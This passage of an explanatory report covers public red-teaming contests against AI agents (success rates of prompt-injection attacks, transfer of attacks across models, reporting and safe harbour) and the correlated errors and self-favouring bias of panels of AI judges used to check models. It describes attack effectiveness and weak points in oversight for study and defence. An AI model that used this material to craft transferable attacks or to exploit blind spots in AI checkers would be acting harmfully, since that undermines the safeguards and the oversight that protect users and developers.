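| Successes per 100 attempts | About 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Every model in both contests failed at least some of the time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives a higher attack success rate for the spring contest, 12.7%, because it divides successes by the number of user sessions, and a session can include many attempts. By that measure, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%.

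In the later contest, the share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because participants could read the agent's conversation before attacking and knew which action to aim for. The organisers had also asked companies to switch off any extra filters.

**Attacks carried over easily from resistant models to weaker ones, but not the other way.** Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Those that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, never worked on Opus. The organisers of the spring contest found something similar when they tried 4,700 selected attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest.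 Ten attempts per scenario broke most of the models in nearly every scenario.

One participant submitted all 63 versions of an attack that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Even if the other 463 participants had found nothing, the contest would have exposed a weakness shared by several companies' products.

The same data show that the formula overestimates the chance of success over many attempts. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, they should have succeeded at least once in about 80% of the scenarios, but they did so in only 35%. Some scenarios were probably much harder than others, and some attracted less effort. Later attempts are also often variations on earlier ones.

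### The contests of 2026

Gray Swan repeated the agent contest several times between January and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. In October it opened its largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

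Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 public contests since September 2024, covering 147 models. In the newest, which ended on 27 November 2026, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates can't be compared directly with those of 2025 because the tasks changed. Even at a rate of 0.3%, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

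A contest can also end without anyone finding a fault. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract secrets from an assistant by emailing it. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and all of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. If each attempt had independently had a 0.05% chance of working, the chance of them all failing would have been about 5%. The result is encouraging for one assistant with one carefully worded set of instructions, but many of the emails may have tried the same few ideas, in which case the attempts were not independent.

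### What contests add to companies' own tests

Companies had presumably tested most of these models themselves, so the contests exposed weaknesses that their own testers had missed or could not fix. But neither of the 2025 contests gave in-house experts the same targets and amount of time. The results therefore don't show whether a public contest finds more faults for the money than a good internal team.

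Contests have a clearer advantage over a fixed list of test attacks. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, points out that real attackers adapt to the defences they meet. Contest participants do too, whereas a fixed list soon goes out of date. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences whose developers had reported no successful attacks.

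Software can also adapt, and is much easier to scale up than a contest. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to attack its other models because existing red-teaming methods could not keep up. But automated attackers, like people, can repeat themselves.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment in which researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One tool produced 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist each collection and tested both copies with three new attacks. The copy trained on the larger collection failed in up to 47.5% of tasks, compared with up to 27.5% for the other copy.

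The researchers think much of the larger collection was rewordings of a few tricks. The test had only 40 tasks, chosen because the original model was known to fail them, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. A company's claim that its agent has faced thousands of successful attacks therefore means little unless the company also reports how many kinds there were. In the late-2025 contest, the organisers removed an attack as a duplicate only if its text was identical to another's, so rewordings still counted.

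### Who searches, and for what

The 50 most active of the 464 participants in that contest accounted for about 88% of the activity. This matters less in a search for faults, where skilled people ought to find most of them, than in a vote, where it would give a small group most of the power. But it means the crowd was less varied than its size suggests.

The pool of contestants may become even less varied. The top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at tricking chatbots. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill, so fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The company has added exercises and certificates for beginners. Prize money may not keep many people involved, since Gray Swan paid only 161 of the participants in spring 2025.

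Prizes also steer people towards certain faults. The spring contest rewarded the total number of successes, speed, and being first to break a particular model in a particular way. Rewarding the total encourages people to reuse one trick on easy targets, while a prize for being first encourages them to try something new. Attacks that beat the most resistant models carry over best to other models, but they are rare. Of the 2,679 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues reran, 344 had succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 against Claude Opus 4.5.

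A list of targets also discourages people from looking for faults that the organisers haven't thought of. The organisers of a later DEF CON contest tried to avoid this by asking for flaws missing from a model's published documentation, as one of its winners explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*. Finding such flaws is closer to what outsiders do best, but the entries are harder to judge because someone has to decide whether an unexpected behaviour is a flaw.

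### Reporting a fault without an invitation

Contest participants have permission to attack the models, but people who test a product on their own initiative may be breaking its terms of service. A speaker in the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* described researchers who feared losing their accounts or their chance of a job at the company. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. The US Justice Department had already said it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main computer crime law, according to CyberScoop. But that policy does not stop a company from closing a researcher's account or suing.

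*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a system modelled on how software companies handle security bugs. Researchers would submit standard reports and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports of many kinds of flaw and offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish people who follow the rules. A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect. The contest results strongly support sharing reports in this way, because an attack found on one company's model often works on another's.

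Companies have since adopted parts of the proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay outsiders to report bugs, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. The safe harbour can protect researchers only where companies agree to it. In March OpenAI (2026) began accepting public reports of safety and misuse problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities.

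OpenAI handles biological risks more privately. Its bounty programme offers rewards for a single prompt that defeats the model's safeguards on a set of dangerous biology questions, and in July OpenAI (2026) doubled the top reward to $50,000. Only approved testers can take part, and under the terms in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) they must not disclose their findings. There is good reason for this secrecy, since a published prompt could help someone make a weapon, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether OpenAI has fixed the fault.

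Sharing between companies is still limited. After the late-2025 contest, Gray Swan gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open ones, and gave the full set to the UK and US government institutes. A company would not automatically see an attack on a rival's closed model, even if the same attack worked on its own model. The institutes could warn the company, but the contest did not require companies to fix the faults. Developers also cannot fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

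## Panels of AI models that check other models

Human testers are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use AI models to check other models' work. A model in this role, usually called a judge, might decide whether an answer is correct or which of two replies is better. Any judge makes mistakes, so some developers use a panel of several and follow the majority.

### Why three checkers should beat one

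The argument for panels comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 and that *Bridging Dependence* (2026) calls a cornerstone of democratic theory. The theorem covers an odd-sized group choosing between two possible answers, where each member has the same chance of choosing the right one. If that chance is above one half and the members err independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

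Take three checkers that are each right 90% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

- all three: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%
- exactly two: 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 24.3%

The total is 97.2%, so the panel cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

Independence means that one checker's mistake on a case doesn't make another's more likely. Now suppose that half of all cases have a shared cause that makes the three checkers agree, such as a false claim that they all learned from the same web pages. On those cases the panel is no better than one checker, much like crowd workers who all copy the same chatbot. The error rate becomes

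0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2.8% = 6.4%

Each checker is still right 90% of the time, but the panel makes more than twice as many mistakes. Adding more checkers of the same kind cannot bring the panel's error rate below 5%, because the shared cases alone contribute that much.

The shared cause also makes agreement weaker evidence. A unanimous verdict is wrong about 0.14% of the time if the checkers are independent, but 5.8% of the time with the shared cause.

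Split verdicts are weak evidence, even from independent checkers. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), when the checkers are independent, the chance that the majority is right depends only on each checker's accuracy and the margin of votes. A two-to-one verdict from the three checkers is right 90% of the time, the same as a single checker's verdict.

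### When one objection is enough

A panel could instead reject a piece of work if any checker objects. Suppose each checker misses 10% of faulty work and wrongly objects to 10% of sound work.

| Rule | Mistake | Independent checkers | Half of cases have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority decides | Accepts faulty work | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| Majority decides | Rejects sound work | 2.8% | 6.4% |
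| Any objection counts | Accepts faulty work | 0.1% | 5.05% |
| Any objection counts | Rejects sound work | 27.1% | 18.55% |

If three checkers make independent errors and each misses 10% of faulty work, a rule requiring all three to approve accepts only 0.1% of faulty work (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The rule also rejects more than a quarter of sound work. When the checkers share errors, the rule is 50 times more likely to accept faulty work, so it is barely safer than a majority vote and still rejects far more sound work.

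In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) tested how many approvals a panel should require. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. Setting the number of approvals according to how serious each kind of mistake is, and allowing for shared errors, reduced losses by 15.7% compared with majority voting. About four fifths of this reduction came from considering the seriousness of the mistakes. A developer who knows each checker's error rates but not how often the checkers err together can therefore get most of the benefit.

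### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how independent real models are. They used multiple-choice answers from 71 models on Helm, a set of tests run by Stanford University, and from 349 models on a ranking by Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models. Two good models often agree just because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

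When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, which usually had more options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. Among models on Hugging Face, sharing a company raised the agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Attacks in public contests also often worked on several companies' models.

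Some similarities were hard to predict from public information. When a model from Google and one from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Pairing them would have given a developer almost no added variety.

Giving several judges the same instructions can also make their errors more alike, as *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) suggests.

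### Judges that favour similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether similarity affects judging. Their measure of similarity compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would:

similarity = (actual agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. In the opening example, two independent checkers would both be right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. The shared cause raises agreement to 91%, so their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

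Nine AI models judged other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct, but 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, answering 51% of questions correctly compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model.

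Choosing a judge from another company is therefore not enough to avoid favouritism. Kim and colleagues explain that it can arise when a judge accepts a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. The judge also rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong. As a result, judges in their tests overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones, which is a serious drawback for a developer checking its newest and most capable model.

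The problem of shared mistakes may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, but did not establish why. The models they tested are now at least about two years old, but tests of newer models have also found strongly correlated errors.

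### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. To estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

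In the opening example r is 0.5, so the three checkers are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 votes. On Kohli's main test r was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth only 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6 votes.

In the first two tests, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the more likely explanation of a situation, and in the fourth, they chose the better of two replies.

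| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Replies (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first test, 9.1% of the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped.

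Comparing panels with the best single judge is a little unfair, because a developer needs to know the right answers to find out which judge is best. Kohli notes that an earlier study by Verga and colleagues found that panels beat the average judge. A panel can therefore protect a developer from relying on a bad judge.

Kohli also estimated that groups of people were worth about twice as many votes as the AI panel. But in the three tests where he made this comparison, the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so people as a group could never be wrong.

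Larger panels don't solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on versions of the first three tests and found that the panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes.

AI models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas earlier research found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models together were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes everyone's forecast wrong in the same direction.

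### Shared flaws or hard questions?

Models that share no particular flaw can still fail together because some questions are hard. Suppose two models answer every easy question correctly and 80% of hard ones, and half the questions are hard. Each is right 90% of the time. If their errors on hard questions are independent, both are wrong on 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2% of all questions. That is twice the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all questions.

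*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the Helm and Hugging Face data using a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and some of it became slightly negative. Garg also worked on the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, so the paper partly revises his own findings.

The correction may go too far, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own mistakes. If every model has the same flaw, the questions that expose it look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models did not seem unusually alike. The similarity appeared only when they added other companies' models.

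Kohli avoided this problem by measuring difficulty according to how much people disagreed about each item. On the first test, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the prediction for independent judges. A finer measure raised that share to 13.5%, and most of the gap remained unexplained on the other tests too. These results are better evidence of shared flaws, although a question that is easy for people can still be hard for models.

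A panel is also weaker when its models find the same questions hard. In the example with easy and hard questions, a majority of three such models would be wrong 5.2% of the time instead of 2.8%. A different kind of model might catch a flaw that the others share, but hard questions may require better checkers or more evidence.

### One algorithm for many decisions

Shared errors also matter when organisations decide separately. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field is planted with the same crop.

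Kleinberg and Raghavan's "Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" (2021) proves that monoculture, in which many parties rely on the same algorithm, can do harm even without a disaster. In its model, two firms each hire one person, in random order. Each can use its own recruiters or a shared algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice. If they rank candidates independently, the second firm can often hire its own first choice, who is likely to be better. Under certain conditions, each firm gains by adopting the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had.

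*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examined how often different systems fail the same people. If three systems each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, all three will reject the same 10% if their mistakes are identical, but only 0.1% of applicants will be wrongly rejected by all three if their mistakes are independent. In experiments with credit and census records, systems trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often than systems trained on separate samples.

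Evidence is mixed on whether systems built on the same model make similar mistakes. In tests on photographs, systems trained from scratch made more similar mistakes than those built on a shared model. In language tests, the systems that changed the shared model least made the most similar mistakes. The claim that systems built on one model reject the same people therefore has weaker support than the same claim about systems that share training data.

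*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) reports that commercial systems also tend to fail on the same inputs. On one set of spoken digits, systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates from 21.7% to 47.2%. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors were independent. Across 11 datasets, improvements to one system mostly helped people whom another system already served correctly.

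Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics exaggerate the danger of exclusion, because if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be left without one whichever algorithms employers use. Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of varied judgement more seriously. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found only a limited loss of overall welfare in its model of a hiring market.

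The argument about jobs doesn't apply to checking AI models, because there is no fixed number of faults that must get through. But Hedden and Raghavan also suggest a remedy that does apply, which is to combine several different algorithms into one system. This can preserve the benefit of varied judgement even if everyone uses that system.

### When mixed panels help

Panels of different models have sometimes done clearly better than repeated answers from one model. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) found that the best panel using one model with three different prompts answered 87.2% of legal questions correctly, while a panel of five models with different architectures reached 91.9%. The researchers had searched for the best five, which could have inflated the result, but a simple vote among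 nine models also reached 91.9%. Pairs of models from different families disagreed on 17.5% of questions, compared with 11.4% for pairs from the same family. In the panel of five, one model tended to say yes too often and the other four tended to say no too often, so their errors could partly cancel out.

Asking the same model again adds little. When Li and Hai took three answers from one model, its errors were so similar that majority voting barely reduced losses.

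Using models from different companies can help, but it doesn't guarantee different errors. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle risk, compared all ten possible three-member panels from a pool of five judges. The two most accurate panels used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while panels with two models from one company ranked lower. But in Kohli's main test, models from the same family had only slightly more similar errors than models from different families, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies.

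*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found that a checker from a different model family shared at least as many errors with the first judge as one from the same family. Pairing a judge that was reluctant to give a verdict with a more decisive one worked better, but even the best combination did no better than a single small model.

Differences in how models produce their answers may be a better guide to which models will fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimated these differences on ten benchmarks. Pairs of models that differed more shared fewer failures, even after accounting for capability. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers did not predict shared failures.

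Checkers can also work from different information. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model to identify members of the public speaking at city council meetings, in three set-ups with different examples or surrounding context. Each set-up was right 84.7% to 86.7% of the time. A majority vote among them was right 87.7% of the time, a small gain that did not require a second model. A bigger difference in evidence might help more, such as letting one checker run a program while another only reads it, but this experiment did not test that.

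The most direct way to build a mixed panel is to compare the judges' mistakes on cases with known answers. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges, then replaced one or two members whose errors overlapped with the others'. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, yet the panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The researchers chose and tested these panels on the same items, so some of the improvement may be luck. A developer could check by testing the panel on known cases that weren't used to choose it.
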